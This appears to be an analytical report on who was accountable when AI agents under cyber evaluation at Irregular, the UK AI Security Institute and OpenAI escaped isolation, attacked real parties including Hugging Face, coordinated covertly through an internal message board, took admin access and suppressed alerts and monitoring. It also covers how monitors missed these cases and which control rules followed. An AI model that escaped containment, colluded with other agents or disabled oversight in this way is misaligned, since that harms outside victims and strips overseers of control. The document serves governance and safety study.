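| Check that the network was sealed | Irregular; Anthropic, if it had access | Nobody | Anthropic, but its contractual rights are not public |
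| State the scope of the test | Anthropic, in the prompt; Irregular, in the scenario | Anthropic as a company, for the prompt | Irregular, if it saw the final prompt; not public |
| Watch the runs live | Either company | Nobody | Not public |
| Review the logs afterwards | Anthropic, for transcripts; Irregular, for any network logs | Anthropic as a company, for a sample of transcripts; nobody for network logs | An outside investigator, since September, for transcripts |
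| Stop a run | Either company | Nobody beforehand; both companies stopped tests once they knew | Not public |
| Tell the victims | Either company | Anthropic as a company | The victims, but only once they knew of the attack |

No row contains a person's name. This proves little, since companies seldom publish their internal charts and both firms may well have had somebody assigned to each task. But Anthropic's admissions suggest that any such arrangement was weak where the two companies' work met. Anthropic said that carefully validating every internet path before the tests, and monitoring the tests live, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. An earlier company-wide security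 drive had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

Anthropic had some power over this work, unlike the customer that defenders of the control principle usually have in mind. It wrote the prompt and held the transcripts of the runs. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, four days before it notified Irregular, so it evidently did not need the contractor's consent. Each of the seven runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic therefore had a usable power to stop and at least part of the power to inspect, but for months nobody used either on the runs that mattered.

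However, the runs are harder to monitor than their length suggests. Nobody can read 141,006 transcripts, and Irregular points out that logs of hacking tests are full of behaviour that would normally set off an alarm. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Automated monitors can fail too. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the old transcripts, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but one that reviews the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

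Checking the network is much easier, because somebody can run a short script inside the environment before the test starts to see whether it can reach an outside website. Under the reasonable-steps test, a safety owner at Anthropic could defend the failure to spot seven bad runs among so many fairly well, but she would have had trouble explaining why nobody had asked for a network check.

Neither company has said who would have paid for a live monitor or an extra day of checks. The 48-to-72-hour turnaround and Lahav's reference to time pressure suggest that Irregular had little slack. It is not clear from the public statements who set that deadline. If the developers did, they controlled the time available, which was what a careful check needed most.

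### Irregular's post-mortem

Irregular published its findings on a Friday in August. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that the post was unsigned. In the post, Irregular says that all the public disclosures trace back to one underlying issue in "a single evaluation scenario", that it has fixed the issue, and that the disclosures are "not materially separate incidents". The post then focuses on the scenario in which the invented company shared its name with a real one.

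That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three July incidents had a different fictional scenario. If only one scenario was faulty, Irregular could fix it and check only the customers who had used it, but if several scenarios shared the same open connection, every run in the environment needs checking. The scope of the fault mattered in practice, because Anthropic had to extend its own search in August after missing some transcripts with internet access.

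Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, set out the main criticisms in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He objected that a shared cause does not turn several break-ins into one. He also found that Irregular gave three explanations for the name clash. It blamed human oversight, said the real domain was too obscure for its background check to find, and warned that people keep registering new domains after a test has been designed. The first is a failure of process, the second an unavoidable limit, and the third an accident of timing. Irregular's promise to recheck names before every run directly addresses only the third.

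Woodward's other complaint, which bears most closely on accountability, was that the post gave no dates, no named owners for the corrective measures, and no criteria by which outsiders could verify the improvements. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. Irregular promised, for example, to expand its manual review of model behaviour and to set up an internal team to challenge its own security assumptions. Without a date or a named owner, a customer can't tell when the team should be in place or whom to ask about it.

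Irregular could fairly reply that its investigation was still going on and that its customers know more than the public does. It may have given Anthropic and OpenAI a list of actions with a name beside each one. But the victims were not customers and have no contract under which to ask for that list. Irregular says it "ensured that the affected parties were notified", but does not say who told them or when. According to The Record, none of the companies has said publicly whether it informed regulators.

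### Questions from Congress

In a letter released on 10 August, Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 21 colleagues in Congress asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, 17 questions, including several about the division of work (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They asked whether Anthropic had verified the integrity of its partner's environment, why Irregular had not detected the incidents, and whether Anthropic had helped design or review Irregular's logging and monitoring.

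Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and asked narrower questions. He asked whether anyone at either company had noticed unexpected outbound traffic before 23 July, whether anyone had collected network logs, and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". He wanted answers by 15 September.

His question distinguishes two failures that need different fixes. If a named reviewer missed the traffic, the company needs to look at that person's tools, training and workload. If there was no reviewer, somebody more senior failed to create the job. A third possibility is that each company believed the other was reading the logs, as with the bystanders in Darley and Latané's experiment.

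Casar's question about logs seems to have received no public answer. Anthropic's September assessment addressed several of his other points. It disclosed the fourth incident and published results of experiments on what the models appeared to believe. Casar can ask questions and pass judgement in public, which is part of the role Bovens assigns to a forum. But an individual member of Congress cannot compel a company to produce its logs. That power lies with the House, the Senate and their committees.

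METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, may find out more. Its agreement with Anthropic lets it see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, until about early November if it began when Anthropic announced it, and the parties can extend it. METR does not seem to have published any findings yet. It could learn who at Anthropic was meant to check what, but Anthropic has not said whether METR also has access to Irregular's staff and network logs.

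### The British institute that ran its own test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a test itself, which makes the case a useful comparison. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

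Here AISI had intentionally given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The agents did not escape, but the institute made an error of judgement. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and, in its own words, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems on the morning of 28 July. Within about an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. The behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July, whereas the incidents at Irregular went undiscovered for months. AISI could act quickly because the people who saw the alarm, the people running the test and the people who could switch off the machines all worked for the same body. It was also lucky that the agent was using Tor, a network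 that hides where internet traffic comes from, because Tor traffic stands out. AISI admits that it had no live monitoring designed for the evaluation.

In *Control ownership perspective*, Ciaran Martin held AISI responsible because the operation was AISI's, although the tools came from Anthropic and OpenAI. His rule works well when one organisation chooses the settings, writes the instructions and runs the machines. It is harder to apply to the Irregular tests, where Anthropic supplied the model and the prompt, Irregular supplied the network, and either could plausibly describe the operation as partly the other's.

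AISI's experience also suggests that putting everything under one command is not enough. The institute could inspect and stop its own test, and had itself made the decision about internet access, but its agents still targeted real people. Unified control made the response faster and the responsibility clearer, but someone still had to check whether the previous year's settings were safe for newer models.

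### What new rules would give a developer

Anthropic resumed outside testing under practices it published on 31 August. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices, and says it follows them internally.

By default, the test must run in a hardened environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and somebody must verify this before every evaluation. The tester should first have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision. The tester should also confirm that the task has a solution, because agents that cannot reach their target tend to look elsewhere. During the test, a monitor given the test's scope should alert a human and end any run that goes outside it.

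Under the practices, testers should also prompt the model with an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of a claim, such as "You do not have internet access". If the contractor leaves a connection open, the claim becomes false and misleads the model, but the instruction still applies. The developer's safeguard therefore no longer depends on the contractor having set up the network correctly.

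Of the four powers, the practices mostly strengthen Anthropic's power to decide. Anthropic can set conditions for using its unreleased models and presumably withhold a model from a tester who refuses them. In August it said it was asking for a commitment, but by September it was referring to requirements that partners "must meet". The tester has most of the power to stop a run, since its monitor ends the exercise. For tests that need internet access, Anthropic says it will work with the tester to establish whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds.

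The published practices give Anthropic no express right to inspect the tester's network or logs. They call for verification but leave it mostly to the tester, so the firm that builds the environment may also certify it, which falls short of assurance. They also don't address funding. Thorough probing before each evaluation takes time, and a contractor with a three-day deadline will struggle to do it as promised unless the developer extends the deadline or pays for more staff.

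OpenAI announced a review of the same area on 4 August. It said it would look at how it agrees the scope of outside tests, assesses requests for internet access, and sets expectations for monitoring, stop conditions and incident reporting. A developer that wrote terms on all of these into its contracts would gain a say over several of the tasks in the table, but OpenAI did not say what terms it would demand.

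SC Media's commentary article *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* makes a proposal that would fill part of the gap in inspection. It asks whether a tester who discovers a wrong setting three months after a job could tell if that customer's runs had used it. Ordinary testing contracts define the targets and the stop conditions, but they are written on the assumption that the environment behaves as both sides think it does. The article recommends that every evaluation leave a "receipt", similar to the records that software companies keep of changes to live systems. Those records show which version ran, which configuration applied, who approved it and what changed.

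A right of this kind would have been useful in July. Anthropic had to infer from its transcripts which runs might have had internet access, and it missed some. With a record of configurations, it could have asked Irregular for a list of those runs. Irregular's other customers could have done the same without waiting for Irregular to contact them. The receipt would also name whoever gave the approval, which no company's public account of these tests has done. However, it would only let the developer inspect past tests, not stop one in progress, and it would work only if someone at the developer had the job of asking.

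On 16 October, three US government agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they include ways to rapidly block or end an agent's activity, independent external auditors, and a risk assessment before each training run or evaluation, with the run or evaluation starting only when "leadership" is satisfied. A company could follow that advice without deciding which leader must be satisfied.

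The White House took a firmer line on telling victims after Anthropic reported separate incidents in which a model had, among other things, submitted visa applications through a public government form. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes officials as saying on 9 October that notification and repair are "not optional" for any AI company. The officials did not explain what would happen to a company that failed to comply. They tied the duty to incidents involving a company's own models, so the developer would be responsible for telling victims even when the faulty network belonged to a contractor. To do that, the developer needs a contract that requires the contractor to tell it about incidents promptly.

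## Warnings that did not reach the right people: OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past their isolation and broke into Hugging Face. Unlike the tests at Irregular, this one ran on OpenAI's own systems and did not depend on an outside firm. OpenAI employees noticed the first signs of trouble more than six weeks before the intrusion, but the leaders who handled the last alarm before the intrusion did not know, or did not grasp, what their colleagues had seen.

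The public record of those weeks comes almost entirely from OpenAI. It published a technical report on 26 August, along with a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI wrote in the report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in the post.

### Who knew, and who could stop it

In late May, what OpenAI calls "an internal team" was the first to notice agents reaching the internet without permission and an agent using an internal software service as a message board to communicate with other agents. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom it told, or whether it could have halted the work. Much of the activity happened in training runs, and interrupting the training of a new model is a bigger decision than ending a test. But waiting was also risky. OpenAI later found that agents' unauthorised exchanges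 became more serious over one of the training runs behind the model that led the intrusion.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a running evaluation that used ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. They also recognised that agents were using the internal service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that stopping the run "was not required", and it continued.

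The word "advised" leaves it unclear who had the power to stop the evaluation. If the on-call staff were advising the researchers who ran it, those researchers made the decision, perhaps without knowing what had happened in May. If nobody else was involved, the on-call staff in effect made the decision themselves. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers conducting the evaluation. OpenAI has not said whether the on-call staff spoke to them.

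By tracing the alarm to a hacking test, the staff had learned only where the activity came from, and that did not make it acceptable. They may have thought the test explained the alarm, because a hacking test is bound to set off hacking alarms, as Irregular said of its own logs. They also seem not to have known that agents had gained administrator control of the internal service the day before.

OpenAI discovered this on 5 July, after heavy agent activity had crashed the service. Responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness they had found. They had the power to shut down the service but did not know the history. OpenAI says the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' messages were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Yet responders had identified the message board eight days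 earlier. Either nobody passed their finding to those leaders, or it arrived as a detail of an old alert and nobody saw what it meant.

The missing history affected the repair, because a leader who knows of only one compromised service will fix it and carry on. Knowing that agents had been reaching the internet since May, and sharing what they learned, gives a leader reason to expect them to look for another way out. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July and has not said who approved the restart. According to its timeline, agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

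The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC. Its responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Before then, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The UK AI Security Institute stopped its own runs within about an hour. On 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face.

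Even then, stopping everything took time. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still running. Someone with the power to stop a model can miss running copies if nobody has a reliable list of where they are.

### Would an owner have been told?

Someone who received all the warnings would have had a good chance of seeing the connection between them. The May team saw odd model behaviour, the June responders saw a security alert from a hacking test, and the July responders saw a crashed and compromised service. Each could have had an unremarkable explanation, but together they showed a pattern of agents getting past their limits and helping each other do it. Anyone who knew of that pattern would have found it hard to restart a hacking evaluation two days after the latest warning. OpenAI says that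 this sort of behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. If one person had been responsible for both, employees would at least not have had to choose a category before reporting what they saw.

OpenAI already had leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, and they did not understand what was happening. Adding a safety owner to that group would not necessarily have given her a way to find out. She would have depended on what other people thought worth telling her. On-call staff who believed that a run could continue would have had little reason to escalate it, especially out of hours. All three security alerts fell on weekends, the second just after the Fourth of July, so an owner would have needed a deputy on duty with the same powers.

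She might also have heard about the June alert and agreed with the staff. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the isolated environment, so she would have had some reason to trust it. The British institute misjudged its own test in a similar way.

The pessimistic answer seems more convincing for May and June. An owner would probably have missed those warnings unless a rule required people to send them to her however important they seemed. A rule to report "anything serious" would not have been enough, because the June staff evidently did not think the matter was serious enough to stop the run. A rule to report any agent that reached the internet without permission would have covered the May sighting, and a similar rule about agents communicating across separate tests would have covered the June warning.

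The restart on 7 July is different because OpenAI knew by then that it had a serious compromise, and senior people were involved. If a restart had required an owner's signature, she would have had an obvious moment to ask whether anybody had seen agents misuse the service before. The June responders, and perhaps the May team, could have told her. She would still have had to ask, and a signature can become a formality, but she would not have needed to spot a faint signal among thousands of test runs.

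A safety owner with a budget could have helped even earlier. Before the incident, OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It ran on many training runs and on most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate after studying the incident closely, so it may overstate how well the software would have worked. Even so, someone could have found and fixed the gap in coverage in advance, without any warning from May or June. OpenAI has not said who decided where the software would run.

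### Pausing by default

OpenAI is changing both how warnings are passed on and how they are handled. It is centralising its incident response by adding to its existing plan a procedure for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what developers intended. The procedure will list the kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. If staff follow it, escalating a case like the May sighting or the June finding should not depend on one person's judgement of its importance.

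OpenAI says the procedure will also specify which teams must take part and clarify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. It has not said that any one person will be accountable for the whole response. A list of teams could involve the right people and still leave them unsure who decides.

OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors surface concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the people who receive them are allowed to end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. CyberScoop reported that unresolved problems would pause the work automatically, but by OpenAI's own description, staff are for now expected to pause it themselves. OpenAI says it is working on a system that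 would end an evaluation when nobody responds to the page.

A default to pause changes what happens when people are unsure. In June, the run continued because the on-call staff were not persuaded that it had to stop. Under the new rule, a run with a severe alert should stop unless somebody can show that the alert is wrong. Staff do not need to know about earlier warnings or work out what the agents are doing, only to recognise that they can't rule out a problem in time. The rule therefore protects outsiders even when the responder lacks information that a sound judgement would depend on.

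Pausing by default also makes sense when one mistake would do much more harm than the other. Suppose that letting a real escape continue would do 100 times as much harm as pausing a harmless test. Pausing is then the better choice even if there is only a 1 in 50 chance that the escape is real. An employee deciding alone may choose differently, because colleagues will complain about a needless pause straight away, while an escape may harm a company the employee has never dealt with. With a default, the employee doesn't have to persuade anyone that the test should stop.

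The rule might not have changed the June decision, though. The alert was accurate, since agents were scanning the network, so on a plain reading of the rule staff would have had to pause. But they could also have called the alert a false positive because such activity is expected in a hacking test. The outcome depends largely on whether "false" means that the activity did not happen or that somebody has explained it. OpenAI would do better to require evidence that the activity stayed within the limits of the test.

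A pause triggered by an alert works only if the alert arrives. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that agents inside OpenAI read secrets in July, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's attorney general says OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent silences the monitor, nobody receives a page and the 30 minutes never begin. A stricter default would pause work whenever the monitor stopped sending a signal that it was running.

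The default still needs an owner. Someone has to choose which alerts count as severe, check that staff are not dismissing them to keep work moving, and decide when paused work can restart, which cannot be left to a timer. OpenAI held back some of its largest training work after the incident and reported "significant cost and delays". Because pauses are expensive, the owner should not also be responsible for release dates.

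### What outsiders could examine

OpenAI let outsiders investigate, but they mostly studied the agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI chose the period for them to examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

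That period excludes the May sighting and the alarm of 19 July. It includes the June decision, but the investigators were examining what the agents did and why. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process or its planned remedies, and they did not see its technical report before publication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

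Their findings are valuable for understanding what the agents did. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Much less is known about what people did, because OpenAI has not published the job titles of those who received each warning, or the on-call staff's reasons for letting the June run continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains no reasoning by OpenAI's employees. OpenAI could protect those employees by withholding their names and still publish their job titles, what they knew and why they decided as they did.

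Without that information, nobody outside the company can apply the reasonable-steps test. If the on-call staff did not know about the May escapes, believed the environment was secure and followed a policy of keeping evaluations running, the fault lies mostly with whoever wrote the policy. They are harder to excuse if they had seen a report of the escapes and had clear authority to stop the run. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing the processes that shaped its response before the incident, but it does not seem to have published this information.

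State governments have sought more information. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena. California opened a formal investigation in September and sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign and missing one are different failures. The June responders saw a sign and judged that the run could continue, which is closer to ignoring it, while the leaders who handled the July compromise appear to have missed it. A court may not need to separate the two to hold the company liable, but OpenAI does if it wants to know whether to fix its staff's judgement or its reporting lines.

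The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later. In Bovens's terms, California is holding the organisation itself to account. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta blames an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If the state wins, the court could impose civil penalties and order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, even if no one establishes who made the June decision.

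The allegations are untested, and the state says it has struggled to get evidence. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the complaint, which says OpenAI responded to subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. A court can order OpenAI to hand over internal records, so the case may eventually reveal who received the warnings.

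On the day California sued, OpenAI agreed to more outside scrutiny, signing agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models. The assessors will have access to some internal systems and can talk to employees, though Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The first assessments concern the models and their safeguards. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. An explanation of the June decision would probably have to come from those employees, so it would be among the hardest findings for Apollo to publish without OpenAI's agreement.

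## The safety posts that AI developers and AI laws create

When OpenAI's on-call staff let the June test continue, the company had a safety advisory group, a head of preparedness and a board committee on safety. It is not public whether any of them heard about the alert, but OpenAI's published rules describe the authority each had, and Anthropic's rules do the same for the officer it appoints. Both sets of rules deal mainly with whether a model is safe enough to release or use more widely. The accidents of 2026 happened at an earlier stage, while the companies were still training or testing their models.

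### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Of the large developers, Anthropic comes closest to naming a single safety owner. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, makes one member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying it out. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, and checks that major contracts are consistent with the policy and that the work gets enough resources. The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, and receives staff reports of breaches.

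Anthropic's chief executive and the officer make the biggest decisions together. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which describes the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. In-house experts write it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for Anthropic's plans. They approve the report before informing the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body of trustees that can elect some of Anthropic's directors.

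The board and the trust must give their own approval in one situation, when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. An extra check is sensible here because any company in a race can make the same argument.

The policy appears to require both the officer and the chief executive to approve a Risk Report, so the officer could block a report by refusing. However, the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them, and the chief executive is presumably the more powerful of the two. It also does not expressly give the officer the right to take the dispute to the board or the trust.

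The officer's power to spend is weaker. An officer can oversee how resources are allocated without holding a budget, and much of the work belongs to other departments. Anthropic acknowledges in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that many of the goals require people to coordinate "across reporting lines". It publishes them partly to put pressure on itself to do this, but even a published safety goal competes with other work. In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for part of its experimental security research from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the same resources for a broader security effort. It argued that this would do more for safety, which may be right.

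By 1 January 2027, another goal on the roadmap is for Anthropic to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. An officer with access to these records would depend much less on what colleagues chose to report when inspecting work. The records would help with contractors only if they included the contractors' logs.

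The policy doesn't mention any power to halt a run in progress. Somebody at Anthropic clearly had that power in July, when the company stopped all its cyber evaluations, but the policy doesn't require that person to be the officer.

The policy also does not name the officer. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer. A chief scientist understands the models and has the standing to get things done, but he also helps run the research that creates the risk. The current policy does not forbid one person from holding both posts. However, staff can report a breach to at least one executive who doesn't work under the officer, and the recipients of any complaint about the officer's own conduct must include a board member.

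### Who advises and who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI divides the same work among several bodies. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group examines evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards, then recommends what to do. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

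The advisory group can ask for more tests and can judge whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. But leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make decisions without it. In the framework's wording, the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". This prevents the group from delaying an urgent decision, but it also lets leadership bypass the group when it least wants the group's advice.

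The Head of Preparedness has a grander title but even less formal power. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) describes the job as leading the technical strategy and execution of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework's appendix on decision-making doesn't mention the post. The person who holds it could produce much of the evidence everyone else relies on and still have no formal say in whether to release a model.

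The post has not been stable either. OpenAI moved an earlier head, Aleksander Madry, to other work in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, and within about five months he had moved to studying AI that improves itself. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and told TNW that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

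In both accounts, senior staff divide the risks by subject. TNW worried that no single team now had a full view of the risks. It also gave the case for the change, which is that a central team can become a place where people file warnings, while specialists who work beside the engineers may get more done. If Jain sees everything her research leaders find and can act on it, OpenAI may have a better safety owner than before. OpenAI does not seem to have said which decisions she can make herself.

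The board committee has the strongest formal power to stop a release. It belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which says the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the for-profit company. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, chairs it, and its newest member is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at the US government's AI testing centre. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general announced when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee can require safeguards, including halting a model's release. But it can act only on problems it knows about, and it depends on management for most of its information. It also could not have decided within minutes whether to stop the June test.

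Google DeepMind, by contrast, relies on councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council review and approve the company's response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability. A council can bring together more expertise than one officer has, but an outsider can't tell which member would have to explain a bad decision.

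The table lists the powers that public documents give each post. Some people may have more influence in practice.

| Post or body | Decide | Inspect | Spend | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Jointly with the chief executive | Risk assessments, major contracts, staff reports | Oversees whether resources are sufficient | Can withhold approval; no stated power over a run in progress |
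| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | Test results and safeguards; can request more tests | Recommends investments | No |
| OpenAI's Head of Preparedness | None stated | Leads work on assessing risks | None stated | None stated |
| OpenAI's leadership | Yes | Receives the group's findings | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's board and its safety committee | Board can reverse decisions | Committee can demand reports | None stated | Committee can halt a release |
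| Google DeepMind's councils | Approve response plans | Review the plans | None stated | None stated |

Only OpenAI's leadership controls both the budget and the final decision. US aviation law gives both to an airline's accountable executive, so the arrangement has a precedent. But OpenAI's chief executive also answers for revenue and release dates, which is the sort of conflict that Porter and colleagues warn about. An airline's executive has a similar conflict, but an outside regulator can take away the airline's licence to fly.

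Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but the company doesn't seem to have published a replacement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. This brings formal review closer to the stage at which the 2026 accidents happened. But the document says only that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, and does not identify who makes them.

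On 9 November, OpenAI also introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page describes as a new way to track and stop AI workloads. Such a tool could help staff find every running copy of a model, which they failed to do in July. It would also make workloads easier to stop, provided the person on duty had permission to stop them.

### Two companies and an Irish board

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May and said the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

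Section 6 of the newer framework, "Allocation of responsibility for risk management", allocates responsibility to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI Ireland Limited, the provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. Its board of directors oversees the risks for EU purposes. The section does not name a person or a job title. It refers readers to an appendix for details of how OpenAI decides on releases, and that appendix gives the final decision to the chief executive or a designee.

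The section on changing OpenAI's framework does name job titles. The Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the Chief Information Security Officer and several others may propose updates, but OpenAI's legal department runs the update process, and material changes go to the board's safety committee and the Irish board.

One advantage of putting the duty on a company is that it remains when employees leave. Within three months of publication, Scandinaro had changed jobs and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had left, as Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported. The legal duty stayed with the company. A company can also pay a large fine or compensate a victim, which few employees could do. And a regulator that holds the company to account doesn't have to work out which of several hundred people made the mistake, so a junior employee is less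 likely to become the scapegoat.

The drawback is that no individual has to expect questions. In the experiments that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed, expecting questions made people think more carefully. If a company's managers expect lawyers to handle the questions and shareholders to pay the fine, the prospect of either may change the managers' behaviour very little.

It is also unclear how much control the Irish directors have. OpenAI does most of its research in the United States, and the framework does not explain what the directors could inspect there or whether they could stop a training run, though internal agreements may give them such rights. The framework is only a public summary of a fuller document that OpenAI keeps for EU purposes. The full version may well assign duties to particular people, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

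OpenAI could keep the advantages of corporate responsibility, which gives victims a defendant who can pay, and still name a person for engineers to contact with concerns.

### What the European and American rules ask for

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies can sign and follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Commitment 8 of its safety and security chapter requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing "systemic risks", the code's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The commitment separates four roles that a single safety owner would otherwise combine.

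A committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body, oversees the company's whole process for managing risk.

Ownership belongs to the executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They delegate parts of that ownership to the managers of particular projects.

Under the code, at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, should help the owners manage risk and check how well they do it. This executive must not also run research or product development.

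Someone such as the head of internal audit is responsible for assurance, with help from outside auditors where appropriate. That person tells the supervisory board whether the company's risk management is adequate.

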